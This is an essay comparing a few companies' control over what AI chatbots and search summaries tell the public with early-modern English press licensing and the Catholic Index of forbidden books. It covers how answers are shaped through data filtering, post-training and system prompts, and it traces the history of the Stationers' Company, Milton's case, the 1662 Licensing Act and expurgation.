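# Concentrated control of AI information intermediaries, compared with early-modern censorship and press licensing

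## How AI systems came to stand between people and knowledge

An information intermediary is whoever stands between people and knowledge and selects or reshapes what reaches them. Press licensers and booksellers once held that position, and search engines have held much of it for the past 25 years. Since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, a growing part of the role has been taken over by chatbots, which answer questions in prose, and by the AI summaries that Google and other search companies place above their links. Both run on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge bodies of text to predict the next word and can therefore write a reply to almost any question. A few companies make the best of these models, which gives them, and the governments that can pressure them, some influence over what the public reads. Rulers sought the same kind of influence over printed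 books from the sixteenth century onward, through licensing, lists of forbidden titles and official censors.

### One question and its hidden parts

Thousands of times a day, users of the social network X ask the chatbot Grok whether something is true. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?*, an essay on AI as a centralising technology, gives the example of a user who asked whether heating and cooling firms really mark up refrigerant by 1,000 to 2,000 per cent. The claim was true, and the user got a verdict without opening a web page.

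*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes how a chatbot usually produces an answer. Every conversation begins with instructions that the operator wrote in advance, now commonly called the system prompt, which tell the model what kinds of answer to give and what to avoid. Many systems then search the web for documents that match the question, attach them to it, and have the model compose a reply from both. The user sees the reply and perhaps a few links, but not the instructions, the documents that the search ranked too low, or those that the model passed over. Search engines rank and bury sources too, but they give the user a page of rival sources to open and compare, whereas a chatbot does the comparing itself.

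It is even harder for users to see how the same system would have answered a month earlier. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built to catch such changes. Every two weeks it asks several models to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues and records which passages they refuse to repeat. In August 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4.1 began to refuse far more material about Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began to refuse material about medication abortion. OpenAI had announced neither change. Texas legislators passed a bill on mailed abortion drugs at about the same time, but the timing does not show what caused the change, and Dai and colleagues offer the coincidence only as a lead for journalists and other researchers.

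### Refusal and silent omission

Gatekeeping power is an intermediary's ability to decide what passes, in what form and to whom. A chatbot's developer can exercise it through refusals, where the model openly declines to answer, or through silent omissions, where the answer leaves out facts or views with no sign that anything is missing. If Grok had refused the refrigerant question, the user would have known to look elsewhere, but if it had confirmed the mark-up and left out whatever the firms say in their defence, the reply would have looked complete.

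Refusals are easier to count than omissions. Across the models that Dai and colleagues tested, refusal rates ran from 1.2 to 3.9 per cent, and GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would. Fewer refusals are an improvement only if fuller answers have replaced them. A test that asks a model to repeat a given text cannot show whether this has happened, because it does not measure what the model includes when it writes its own answer.

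Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, draw a related distinction between censorship, which makes information unavailable, and manipulation, which distorts what the user believes, often without anyone knowing. They regard manipulation as the subtler danger. Silent omission fits both categories, because it misleads the user by withholding information.

### How many people, how few suppliers

By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, and on 31 July the company announced that it had passed one billion active users, CTV News reported. By September OpenAI was claiming 1.2 billion a week. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) explains why the number of distinct people may be lower: in a 2025 study, researchers at OpenAI and several universities counted logged-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie, so a person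 who has two accounts or clears cookies could be counted twice. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the difference.

Google's reach is of the same order. Sundar Pichai, who heads its parent company Alphabet, said in October 2026 that the Gemini app had one billion users (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). That is a monthly count, up by 350 million in a year (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026), so it is not directly comparable with OpenAI's weekly count. AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, reached more than 2.5 billion people by May (Fortune, 2026). People can receive these summaries when they search as before, without choosing an AI product.

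*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February. About half use chatbots, and about a quarter do so every day. Roughly four in ten use them to search for information, one of the two most common uses alongside tasks at work. Six in ten read AI summaries in search results, and another tenth are unsure whether they have. Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026) reports that 61 per cent of adults under 30 use ChatGPT, compared with 19 per cent of those aged 65 and over.

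Only 13 per cent of the Americans in the Pew survey get news from chatbots. The Reuters Institute at Oxford, whose annual survey covers almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, found that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7 to 10 per cent in a year, but just 1 per cent call them their main source. The growth came largely from Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette (2026) noted from the same data that such use is not rising in Britain and the United States. These figures do not support the claim that chatbots have replaced newspapers. The case is stronger for general questions, the sort people once took to a reference book or a search engine.

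Even so, some uses of chatbots for news bear directly on gatekeeping. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news and what it means* (2026) reports that a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them to judge whether a source is reliable. This use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is not free. It gives chatbots a role in assessing news sources as well as relaying the news. Among users, 44 per cent trust news from chatbots, compared with 17 per cent of non-users.

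The same survey found that only 4 per cent of all respondents always or often click through from a chatbot to the original story, against 19 per cent from search. But only 9 per cent in those markets use chatbots for news at all, so roughly four in ten of those users say they regularly click through. People tend to overstate such habits in surveys.

How concentrated the supply is depends on whether one counts users or capable models. Among users, ChatGPT is far ahead. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) reports that 44 per cent of US adults use ChatGPT, 24 per cent Google's Gemini, 17 per cent Microsoft's Copilot, 14 per cent Meta AI, 8 per cent Grok and 6 per cent Anthropic's Claude. The figures overlap because one person may use several.

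A chatbot's popularity is a poor guide to whether its developer can build a strong model. Claude is near the bottom of Pew's list, yet The Argument names Anthropic, its developer, among the field's leading companies, alongside OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Different brands may also share a developer. Sadeddine and colleagues distinguish the developer, who trains a model, from the provider, who offers it to the public and may have bought it from someone else. Ball and Hackemann describe the developers as a handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, protected by high barriers to entry. They give no percentage, and one would mean little without an agreed threshold for what counts as a "capable" model.

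A large share of users lets one company change, in a single afternoon, what hundreds of millions of people read, and a small number of capable developers limits where those people can go if they object. The alternatives may also resemble one another. According to The Argument, the leading laboratories train on overlapping text and recruit from the same few thousand researchers. The essay suggests a possible benefit, since chatbots that err tend to err toward mainstream opinion, which might restore a common set of facts that social media had broken up. But it acknowledges that a shared picture of the world may not be true, and it leaves open who will control it.

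### Three places to shape an answer

A developer can shape what a model tells people when choosing the text it learns from, when training it to behave, and while it is running. Ball and Hackemann compare these three stages. Their main claim is that the methods researchers developed to make models safe would work equally well for censorship. Their ratings, set out below, are expert judgements, not measurements.

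| | Training-data filtering | Post-training | Run-time controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | the training pipeline | the model's parameters | the running service |
| Computing cost | very high | moderate to high | negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | high | moderate to high | low to moderate |
| Ease of change | moderate to difficult | moderate | easy |
| Depth of effect | fundamental | persistent | superficial |

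**Training-data filtering** means choosing what text a model learns from. Every developer does some of it, to remove duplicates, personal details and pornography. The crude method blocks listed websites or discards pages that contain listed words, which is enough to remove a particular event or name. Removing a viewpoint takes a second model trained to recognise it. To change the filter afterwards, the developer has to train the model again from the beginning, which only the richest can afford. A model cannot provide information that was missing from its training data unless someone supplies it in later training or in the conversation. A web search during the conversation can fill some of the gap if it finds the right page.

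**Post-training** is the further training that shapes how a model answers and what it refuses. In the best-known method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to score well with that second model. Whoever picks and briefs these people therefore influences the chatbot's opinions. Newer methods replace much of the human judgement with a written set of principles, which makes the chatbot even easier to redirect, since the developer can edit the principles without collecting new preferences. The results last because they alter the model's parameters, but they are easier to undo than the effects of filtering. Further training can remove them, and users sometimes get round them with carefully worded requests known as jailbreaks.

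**Run-time controls** act on a finished model while it is in use. They include the system prompt and the safety classifier, a separate program that inspects the question or the answer and can block either. A developer can rewrite a system prompt in minutes at almost no cost, and undo the change just as fast. Such changes apparently caused the abrupt shifts in Grok's political answers in 2025. Ball and Hackemann call run-time controls superficial because they leave the model's underlying knowledge intact.

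How deeply a control is built into an AI system matters mainly to technically able users. Someone who reaches a chatbot through its owner's website cannot remove even the system prompt, so the controls that are easiest to apply restrict the general public about as firmly as the hardest ones. Someone who runs an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published, can write a new system prompt, leave out the classifiers and, with some skill, undo part of the post-training, but the gaps that filtering left in the model's knowledge remain.

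### The argument for concern

The case for worrying about all this rests on four premises.

1. People rely on a few intermediaries for much of what they learn.
2. Those intermediaries can shape answers without users seeing it.
3. Someone will have a motive to do so.
4. Exit is hard.

If all four premises hold, a small number of people could limit or distort what the public knows, at little expense and for a long time. Ball and Hackemann identify two kinds of actor that could do this: governments, which can compel developers by law, as China's rules on chatbots already do, and the developers themselves, whose owners may have causes of their own. Users find it hard to leave partly because alternatives are few and costly to build, and partly because they have no reason to leave a service whose omissions they have not noticed. The premises also depend on one another. If users could leave easily,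 a developer that slanted its answers would lose them once the slanting became known, and it would become known sooner if users could see it. Historians have evidence on all four premises, since each has a counterpart in the control of printed books.

Early-modern print is a useful comparison because it also began with a new copying technology, a limited number of producers, and rulers who wanted a say in what they produced. According to The Argument, Western Europe made about 2.7 million books by hand in the fourteenth century, while its printers made some 12.5 million between 1454 and 1500, and the cost of a book fell by two-thirds in the half-century after the press arrived. Authorities responded with press licensing, which required an official to approve a text before anyone could print it. Printing also helped them by concentrating book production in fewer places. The historian James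 Simpson, quoted in the essay, argues that it allowed a "much tighter, centralized surveillance of written production". The comparison is weaker on cost, because print made it cheaper to become a producer of text, whereas training a leading AI model costs so much that only the largest companies and states can attempt it.

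## England's Stationers' Company and press licensing, 1557–1695

From 1557 the Crown allowed a London guild, the Stationers' Company, to control almost all printing in England, and in return the guild helped officials find and suppress books they objected to. This arrangement lasted, with interruptions, for nearly 140 years. Historians can tell from the Company's register of works its members meant to print that, for most of the period, officials had approved far fewer of them than the law required.

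### A guild with a monopoly

The Company grew out of a guild that London's scribes, illuminators, bookbinders and booksellers formed in 1403. It asked Henry VIII for a royal charter in 1542 without success, and obtained one from Mary I in 1557. Under the charter, nobody outside the Company could print anything for sale in England without a separate grant from the Crown. Under rules the members then made among themselves, a member had to get the wardens' approval and enter the title in the register before printing a work. After that, no other member could print it.

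The wardens' approval was separate from an official licence. Wardens checked whether another member already owned the work, while officials checked it for heresy and sedition. Historians disagree about which concern produced the charter. Its preamble is a complaint about "seditious and heretical books rhymes and treatises", and the historian Harry Ransom took this at face value, holding that Mary granted the monopoly in return for policing of the press. Deazley (2008) doubts this in *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557*. A year after granting the charter, Mary still had to issue a proclamation against heretical books, some of them secretly printed in England. Elizabeth I, a Protestant, confirmed the charter in 1559 with its praise of Catholic doctrine intact, which suggests that neither side cared much about the wording.

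The register supports Deazley's doubts. In 1559 Elizabeth ordered that a church commission should license books, yet only about 50 of the 1,600 entries made between 1557 and 1571 record an official licence. Clegg, a historian of Elizabethan censorship whom Deazley follows, puts the share at 3 per cent in the 1560s, 7 per cent in the 1570s and 42 per cent in the 1580s, when the register was starting to resemble the instrument of censorship that Ransom described. Elizabeth's governments mostly suppressed books after publication, using eleven statutes on treason and sedition and eleven proclamations against objectionable works. The licensing figures show how the system worked in its early decades, but they are weaker evidence of Mary's motive, since she may have wanted the Company to police the press even though it worked mainly as a trade association.

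### The Star Chamber decrees

The Crown and the Company tightened the rules together. The Star Chamber, a court of royal councillors and judges, issued decrees on printing in 1566, 1586 and 1637. The 1566 decree extended the ban on unlawful books to any that infringed a royal privilege, an exclusive right to print a work or class of works. Printers who infringed a privilege now answered to the same court as those who printed heresy. According to the archive Primary Sources on Copyright, the holders of the most lucrative privileges held senior posts in the Company at the time.

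The 1586 decree limited apprentices. Kazan (2023), in *Liberating the Press*, treats the 1637 decree as the true precedent for the later Licensing Act because it capped master printers at twenty and fixed how many presses each could keep. *The Star Chamber on printing, 1637*, the court's own record on British History Online, credits the draft to the advice of senior judges, the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London. Cyprian Blagden, a historian of the Company quoted in Primary Sources on Copyright, had no doubt that the Stationers had promoted it for their own benefit. Both accounts can be true, because the decree made the press easier for the bishops to watch and left the Stationers with fewer competitors.

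This system collapsed in 1641, when Parliament abolished the Star Chamber. In June 1643 Parliament, by then at war with the king, brought back licensing and registration by its own order.

### Milton's case against licensing

John Milton attacked the 1643 order in *Areopagitica* (1644), a pamphlet written as a speech to Parliament. He first argued from history that books were "as freely admitted into the world as any other birth" until the Inquisition, and that licensing was a Catholic invention. This was an effective argument to make to a Protestant Parliament, although a rule's origin does not settle whether it is a good rule.

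He next argued that God gave people reason and conscience so that they could judge for themselves. He took learned biblical figures such as Moses, Daniel and Paul as his models. To become learned, a person has to read books of every kind, including heretical ones, so a licenser who reads on everyone's behalf takes over work that each reader ought to do. He added that licensers are fallible, and that their arbitrary judgements would discourage honest authors and deprive the public of useful books.

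Milton answered the fear that bad books would mislead people by arguing that truth would win in a free and open encounter with falsehood. This is the most famous step in his argument and probably the weakest, because it relies on a prediction about how people behave, and a false story can do its damage before anyone corrects it. Edmund Bohun, a licenser in the 1690s, similarly objected to relying on the courts because a seditious paper would have done "a great part of the Mischief" by the time they punished it.

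Milton's case did not depend on the prediction, because he also argued that licensing does not work. He reasoned that a government that hoped to reform manners by controlling print would have to regulate every other pastime too. This argument is in some tension with his warning that licensing would ruin learning, since a rule that fails to stop books should not do much harm to scholarship. Both claims can be true if careful authors obey the licenser while the pamphleteers he was appointed to stop ignore him.

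Milton proposed replacing licensing with a rule that printers, and preferably authors too, register their names, so that the courts could punish a harmful book after publication. He opposed prior restraint, the stopping of speech before publication, which American law later came to treat with special suspicion. He would not have extended this freedom to Catholic writing, which he called "open superstition" that should be stamped out, and he later served as a licenser himself. Kazan finds that opponents of licensing repeated his arguments, sometimes almost word for word, for the next fifty years.

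### One manuscript under the 1662 Act

When Charles II returned in 1660, every law that Parliament had made without a king's consent lapsed, including its rules on printing. Deazley's *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (2008) describes how the king hurried a replacement through, telling the Commons that the "exorbitant Liberty of the Press" had been a great cause of the rebellion. According to the Act's preamble, in British History Online's *Charles II, 1662*, there was "no surer meanes" of preventing seditious books than reducing the number of presses. Parliament deliberately limited the number of printers, whereas there are few leading AI developers mainly because of cost, though proposals for model licensing would add a legal limit.

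The Act divided the work of licensing by subject.

| Subject of the book | Who could license it, in person or by deputy |
|---|---|
| Common law | the Lord Chancellor or the chief judges |
| History of the realm and affairs of state | a Secretary of State |
| Heraldry | the Earl Marshal, who oversaw coats of arms |
| Everything else, including religion, medicine and philosophy | the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Bishop of London |

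The heads of Oxford and Cambridge could also license books printed within their universities, except on law and matters of state.

In 1665, a London bookseller who wanted to publish a history of the civil war had to take the manuscript to a Secretary of State's office, because the book concerned the state. He had to submit everything to be printed, including the title, preface, dedication and tables. For a book in English, the licenser could demand two handwritten copies. If the licenser approved the book, he signed a statement that it contained nothing against the Christian faith, the Church of England, the government or good manners. He returned one copy and kept the other, so that nobody could alter the text without his knowledge.

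The bookseller also had to enter the work in the Stationers' register, which secured his sole right to print it. He then needed a master printer, of whom the Act allowed only twenty, besides the king's and the universities' printers. It also allowed only four master founders to cast type. Each printer admitted under the Act gave a bond of £300 not to print unlicensed books, and most could keep no more than two presses. The printer had to put his name on the book and print the licence at the front, including the name of the official who granted it. Readers in 1665 could therefore see who had approved a book, though not what the author had left out to win approval. A chatbot's user learns much less about the instructions behind an answer.

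Before the book went on sale, the printer had to give the Company three copies on the best paper, one for the king's library and one for each university. Deazley identifies this as the first legal-deposit rule. It is an early precedent for keeping past versions of AI models in a public archive. Shopkeepers had to belong to the trade or hold a bishop's licence to sell the book.

The rules also restricted imports, the most obvious way to evade these controls. Nobody could import English-language books printed abroad. Other foreign books had to enter through London unless a bishop gave special permission, and customs officers could not release them until a scholar chosen by the Archbishop or the Bishop of London had inspected them with a member of the Company. The Company's wardens or the king's messengers could search suspected premises at any time with a constable, although peers' houses required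 a special warrant. A printer who broke the rules was barred from his trade for three years, and for life if he did it again. Judges could add fines, prison or corporal punishment "not extending to Life or Limb".

### Unlicensed books and the Surveyor of the Press

Most publishers ignored the licensers. The bibliographer D. F. McKenzie examined 458 items printed in 1668 and found a licence of any kind in only 52. Kazan notes that the Stationers' register for that year also contains 52 books with licences, which suggests that the Company was letting members enter unlicensed works. Licensing was slow, unpaid reading, and Bohun complained of doing it six or eight hours a day. Pamphleteers writing on current events would not wait for it. Kazan, following the book historian Michael Treadwell, concludes that the government never meant to license everything. Since almost everyone broke the rule,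 officials who disliked a publisher for other reasons could prosecute him for lacking a licence.

The limits on printing equipment were more effective than the rules on texts. Nobody opened a press outside London, York, Oxford and Cambridge until the Act expired in 1695. Inside London the evidence is less clear. Nipps (2014), in *Cum privilegio*, puts the legal limit at twenty presses and estimates that perhaps three times as many were working soon after the Act. But the limit of twenty applied to master printers, who could each keep two presses or, in a few cases, three. The Act also let existing masters continue until deaths reduced their number to twenty. Much of the apparent excess may therefore have been lawful.

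In August 1663 Charles II put Roger L'Estrange, a royalist pamphleteer, in charge of enforcement as Surveyor of the Press. L'Estrange had won the post with a tract arguing that the Stationers were unfit to police their own trade because they profited from the books they were supposed to seize. He wrote that, despite the many seditious works printed since 1660, the authorities had fined no booksellers and prosecuted only one. He wanted six independent surveyors, fewer printers, and punishments ranging from fines to mutilation and death. As Surveyor he depended on informers within the trade, and he obtained dozens of arrest warrants. His targets included shoemakers and fishmongers who sold books on the side.

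His complaint about the Stationers had substance, since they searched hardest for infringements of their own rights. In one raid searchers seized a run of almanacs from the printer Marmaduke Johnson because the Company claimed a monopoly on them. In the early 1660s some printers who wanted a monopoly for themselves asked the king for their own company, hinting that without one they would have to print treason to make a living. Searches also met resistance, and the stationer Richard Janeway had Company searchers arrested for trespass. Francis Smith, another stationer, claimed to have gone to prison forty times in twenty-four years.

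The printer John Twyn was executed for printing a treatise which argued that if magistrates failed to do justice, the people had a duty to carry it out themselves, even against the magistrates. According to Grub Street Project's *John Twyn (1619–1664)*, L'Estrange kept Twyn's premises in Cloth Fair, in the City of London, under surveillance before raiding them in 1663. Twyn was tried at the Old Bailey in February 1664, as were a bookseller, another printer and a bookbinder accused over seditious pamphlets. The court convicted him of high treason and, as Alexander Lawson Archive's *February 19* records, sentenced him to be hanged, cut down alive, disembowelled and beheaded. The Licensing Act allowed no such punishment, and the Crown had relied instead on the older law of treason. It then authorised an official account, *An Exact Narrative of the Trial and Condemnation of John Twin*, presumably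 to warn other printers.

### Six years without the Act

The Licensing Act was temporary, and in 1679 Parliament let it lapse. Titus Oates had invented a Catholic plot to kill the king, which set off a campaign to exclude the king's Catholic brother, James, from the throne. The Whigs, who led the campaign, relied on pamphlets to win support and did not want the court to have a censor. There were 23 periodicals by March 1681, many of them fiercely anti-Catholic.

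Charles II brought unauthorised newsbooks under control without a licensing statute. He issued a proclamation against them in 1680, put printers on trial, and encouraged loyal papers such as L'Estrange's *Observator*. By August 1684 only four periodicals were left, including a list of London deaths and a scientific journal. Licensing was therefore only one way to silence the press, though it may have been the easiest for the government.

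James became king in 1685, and his first Parliament revived the Act. He used his power over the press to promote Catholic books and suppress their critics. The *London Gazette*, the official newspaper, did not report the persecution of Protestants in France, and James had a book describing it burned in public. Many English Protestants came to associate licensing with James and Catholicism, and this remained an argument against the Act after his overthrow in 1688.

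Under William III, both Whigs and Tories saw the licenser's post go to the other party. Tories attacked the Whig licenser James Fraser, and his successor, the Tory Bohun, lasted less than a year. Bohun proved to be the kind of foolish licenser Milton had warned about. In 1693 he approved a tract claiming that William ruled England by right of conquest. Parliament ordered the hangman to burn the tract and asked the king to dismiss Bohun. The Commons still voted to renew the Act that February, by 99 votes to 80, after supporters had placed it in a bill with other expiring laws.

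### The refusal to renew

The philosopher John Locke had complained for years about the price and quality of the Stationers' books. In the winter of 1694–95 he wrote a critique of the Act for his friend Edward Clarke, a member of Parliament. Locke objected to censorship, calling the Act's categories of heretical and offensive books arbitrary, and he saw no reason why a man should not have "the liberty to print whatever he would speak" and answer for it in law. But more than half the paper was about trade. He complained that the "lazy, ignorant Company of Stationers" held a monopoly on the Latin classics, printed them badly, overcharged for them and kept out better foreign editions. He thought it absurd for anyone to own the works of authors who had lived before printing existed, and suggested that rights bought from living authors should end 50 or 70 years after the author's death or the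 first printing.

In February 1695 the Commons dropped the Act from a list of laws to be renewed. The Lords put it back, and on 17 April Clarke presented eighteen reasons for refusing, recorded in British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 11*. The first was that the Act "in no-wise answered the End for which it was made", because it left sedition to the ordinary courts while imposing heavy penalties in matters that concerned neither church nor state. About a dozen others concern trade and practical absurdities. Imported books could rot on the dock while the importer waited for a scholar to inspect them. A customs officer could not open a packet of books without witnesses, yet could not know that it held books until he opened it. A blacksmith risked a £5 fine for making parts for a press he did not know was a press. The last was that the Act exempted the printer John Streater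 by name, and the Commons saw no reason to favour him.

Only a few of the Commons' reasons concern liberty. These include objections to house searches, excessive penalties and the undefined word "offensive". The Commons observed that anti-Catholic books would have been banned under that word if James had still been king. They did not argue in any of the reasons that the state should have no role in approving books. The Victorian historian Macaulay remarked on this omission, and Deazley likewise concludes that the Commons' case had little to do with free speech.

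Kazan thinks this wrongly separates monopoly from censorship. L'Estrange had wanted few printers because they were easier to control, so an attack on the monopoly was also an attack on censorship. The arguments were old, so Kazan looks for what had changed by 1695. After the revolution of 1688 the courts stopped enforcing royal grants of exclusive overseas trade, and from 1694 the new Bank of England needed investors who could read reliable news about public finance. The point about monopoly has direct support, because the Commons questioned whether the Crown had the right to grant printing patents. The link with public credit is more speculative, since none of the eighteen reasons mentions it.

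The Commons intended to keep some regulation of the press, and in March 1695 Clarke introduced a replacement bill. Kazan describes it as free of compulsory licensing, but Deazley's *Commentary on Locke's Second Treatise on Government (1690)* (2008) cites a clause that kept compulsory licensing for books on religion, law and affairs of state. The Stationers, who had gained most from licensing, protested that the bill did not protect their property in books, and the court and the bishops also opposed it. This opposition helped to defeat the bill, which was still in committee when the session ended. The Lords had given way on the old Act on 18 April, and it expired on 3 May 1695.

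### What changed and what stayed

Printing spread quickly after licensing ended in 1695. Kazan reports that London had 50 presses that year and 150 ten years later. A printer set up in Bristol within the month, and others followed in Shrewsbury by 1696 and Exeter by 1698. The *London Gazette* was the only newspaper at the start of 1695, but by the end of the year it had three widely read rivals. Newspapers sold 44,000 copies a week by 1704, and about two dozen provincial papers had appeared by the mid-1720s. Frequent elections also contributed to this growth. A law of 1694 required a general election at least every three years, and the nine held between 1695 and 1713 gave pamphleteers plenty of work.

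Licensing could easily have come back. Deazley counts twelve further attempts to regulate the press by statute in the next ten years, of which only a measure against blasphemy succeeded. The government could manage without licensers partly because it kept its other powers. Within weeks of the Act's expiry, the Lords Justices, who governed while William was abroad, declared that seditious libel, the crime of publishing attacks on the government, was still punishable at common law. Secretaries of State continued to issue warrants for the arrest of suspected writers and printers. The Crown had already used treason law rather than the Licensing Act in 1693, when it executed the printer William Anderton over two pamphlets supporting the exiled James.

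After losing their legal monopoly, the Stationers pressed Parliament for a new law to protect their property. They got the Statute of Anne in 1710, but its terms moved ownership towards authors. Nipps explains that it replaced the Company's perpetual rights with a fourteen-year term for authors, renewable once if the author was still alive. In 1712 Parliament imposed a stamp duty on newspapers and pamphlets. The duty was a form of friction, which makes information harder to reach without forbidding it. Anyone could print the news, but the duty raised its price, which made it harder for poorer readers to buy. Parliament did not remove the last of the newspaper duty until 1855.

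## The Roman Index of forbidden books

The Index of Forbidden Books was a list of works that the Catholic Church told its members not to print, sell, own or read. Rome issued the first Index in 1559 and the last edition in 1948, and the ban stayed in force until 1966. English licensers examined manuscripts before printing, whereas the Church's censors dealt mostly with books already in circulation. Many of these came from Protestant cities that Rome could not control, so the censors had to influence readers as well as printers. Besides burning books, they cut or rewrote passages so that a condemned book could circulate, which was called expurgation, and they granted reading licences that allowed named people to own or read forbidden books.

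### Authors, titles and the rules of 1564

The first lists of forbidden books came from outside Rome. The University of Paris published a formal index in 1544, and within seven years Louvain, Portugal, Venice and Spain had drawn up theirs. *Forbidden Knowledge* (Marcus, 2020) describes how churchmen read such lists from pulpits and nailed them to cathedral doors. In Rome, the pope's theologian and the Roman Inquisition, the tribunal for heresy, did this work. From 1572 they shared it with the Congregation of the Index, which existed only for this purpose.

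Pope Paul IV ordered the Inquisition to prepare the Index of 1559, which condemned about 1,000 writings. According to *Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2021), Rome banned more than half of these because their authors had left the Catholic faith, though the works contained nothing against religion. Printers, booksellers and many scholars thought the list too severe. The Council of Trent, where Catholic bishops worked out their response to Protestantism, tried to revise it but could not agree. A papal commission finished the revision in 1564.

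*Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (Blasutto and de la Croix, 2023) describes the three parts of the new Index. One named heretical authors and banned everything they had written or would write. Another listed particular works by authors who still belonged to the Church, and the last covered anonymous books. Becker and colleagues counted 2,118 authors in the sixteenth-century indexes, about 65 per cent of whom had all their works banned.

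Banning an author saved the censor from reading the books, but it also removed much that no censor objected to. Italian physicians relied on the Protestants Leonhart Fuchs for botany and Conrad Gessner for animals and plants. The 1559 ban also covered books that Protestants had only edited, including many of the best editions of the ancient medical writers. Developers who filter training data by blocking whole websites similarly avoid judging each page, but they lose the harmless pages too.

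The 1564 Index also came with ten rules to guide censors in cases the list did not cover. Some were vague, such as the seventh, which banned obscene books without defining obscenity. Authors also could not count on the Church's views staying the same. Pope Clement VII heard about Copernicus's theory that the earth moves round the sun in 1533 and liked it, but in 1616 the Church put Copernicus's book on the Index, where it stayed for more than two centuries.

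### Dependence on local rulers

Rome held that the Index bound all Catholics whether or not their rulers accepted it. Becker and colleagues show that it had little effect without a ruler's support. Portugal, Bavaria and what is now Belgium adopted the 1564 rules by royal or princely edict, but France and most of Germany did not. Spain adopted the ten rules but never treated a Roman list as binding, because the Spanish Inquisition insisted on compiling its own.

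Venice, one of the largest printing centres in Europe, ignored papal complaints about its books until the 1540s. *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity* (Comino, Galasso and Graziano, 2024) attributes the change to Venice's loss of allies. In 1547 Henry VIII of England died and the Emperor Charles V defeated the German Protestant princes. Venice had been on good terms with England and the princes, and it now faced the Ottoman Empire alone. It set up a magistracy for heresy to win the goodwill of the pope and the emperor. The government drafted lists of banned books in 1549 and 1554 but enforced neither. It began to enforce a list only in 1559, under pressure from Paul IV.

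Venice shared control of the tribunal with the Church. Three clergymen pronounced the sentences, but three Venetian nobles had to authorise any arrest. The tribunal heard 101 cases against the press between 1547 and 1585. The law set fines of 50 to 100 ducats, but judges usually imposed less. Losing stock hurt printers more than fines did. When the authorities burned the Talmud in 1553, the printer Giustiniani lost about 24,000 ducats, according to his son. A law of 1569 let inspectors search shops and storehouses, and within two years they had seized thousands of books. After Rome issued a longer Index in 1596, the Venetian printers persuaded their government to resist its new rules, and Rome gave way. During the seventeenth century banned books began to circulate in Venice again, and eventually Venetian printers produced them.

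### Correcting a condemned book

The 1564 rules let printers and owners keep some condemned books if they removed the offending parts. Owners and inquisitors inked over lines, cut out pages, or glued blank paper over the text, according to Marcus's essay on expurgated books. In his copy of Gessner's *History of Animals*, a reader in Pisa altered the letters of Gessner's name until it was illegible, erased the names of Luther and Erasmus, and marked the places where Gessner's quotations differed from the Catholic Bible. He noted on the flyleaf that the local inquisitor's mandate now made the book safe to read.

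Much of this censorship targeted people rather than ideas. A censor following the Spanish Index of 1612 crossed out a single word in a medical bibliography, one that described Fuchs's writing as useful. Marcus explains that Catholics by then associated usefulness with piety, so the censor could not let a Protestant's work be called useful.

The Church had trouble finding people learned enough to expurgate books. *Forbidden knowledge* (Martin, 2021), a review of Marcus's book, recounts how the first attempt, at Padua, largely failed. Owners refused to hand over their books, and few professors finished the tedious job of marking passages. Later attempts went better, thanks to men such as Girolamo Rossi, a physician from Ravenna. Printers faced a long and unpredictable wait.

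A reader who came to a blacked-out line knew that something was missing and might want to know what it was, as with a chatbot's open refusal. Expurgated reprints revealed less. Venetian printers who reissued a banned title often added a phrase saying that they had revised it with great diligence, so buyers could tell that someone had changed the text but not where. Such editions were closer to silent omission.

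### Physicians and reading licences

In 1559, when no formal system of expurgation or licensed reading existed, Italian physicians complained to local church officials that the bans interfered with their work. They argued that the banned books were useful to medicine and that medicine was useful to Christian society. Over the following century, this argument won them an official way to petition for professional books, though not for forbidden religious works. Lawyers and astronomers could also petition for books in their fields.

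In 1595 the physician Girolamo Mercuriale needed a licence to take his library with him when he moved from Bologna to Pisa. He wrote to a cardinal in Rome that his profession required many books, especially those he had already studied. By 1670 licences were routine enough that Francesco Redi, a doctor who held one from the Roman Inquisition, joked to Leopoldo de' Medici that if God had forbidden him books in Eden instead of fruit, he would have behaved worse than Adam. Physicians also requested books on history, philosophy and astrology, and were especially keen on the works of Girolamo Cardano, a physician who had cast a horoscope of Jesus.

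The Church asked learned men to examine banned books, correct them and explain why they needed them, and so created an official setting for discussing works it had condemned. Marcus calls this the paradox of censorship. In her account, the censorship of medicine helped to spread it to a limited extent. Martin agrees that much reading of banned books went on openly, but notes that licences went mainly to the powerful and to professionals in good standing with the Church. The historian Gigliola Fragnito, whose work Marcus draws on, argues that by suppressing religious books in Italian, the Church created two levels of communication, one for people who knew Latin and a lower one for everyone else. Licences widened the gap by letting people who were already the most educated read what others could not. Releasing sensitive AI findings only to approved experts is a similar arrangement.

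### What happened to printing

Becker and colleagues measured whether the indexes stopped printers from publishing banned authors. They matched the names on the indexes to a catalogue of about 710,000 editions printed in Europe up to 1650. For each index, they compared how often printers in cities within 500 kilometres published banned and permitted authors, before and after the index appeared. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend that affected both groups equally. It relies on the assumption that both groups would have followed the same trend without the index.

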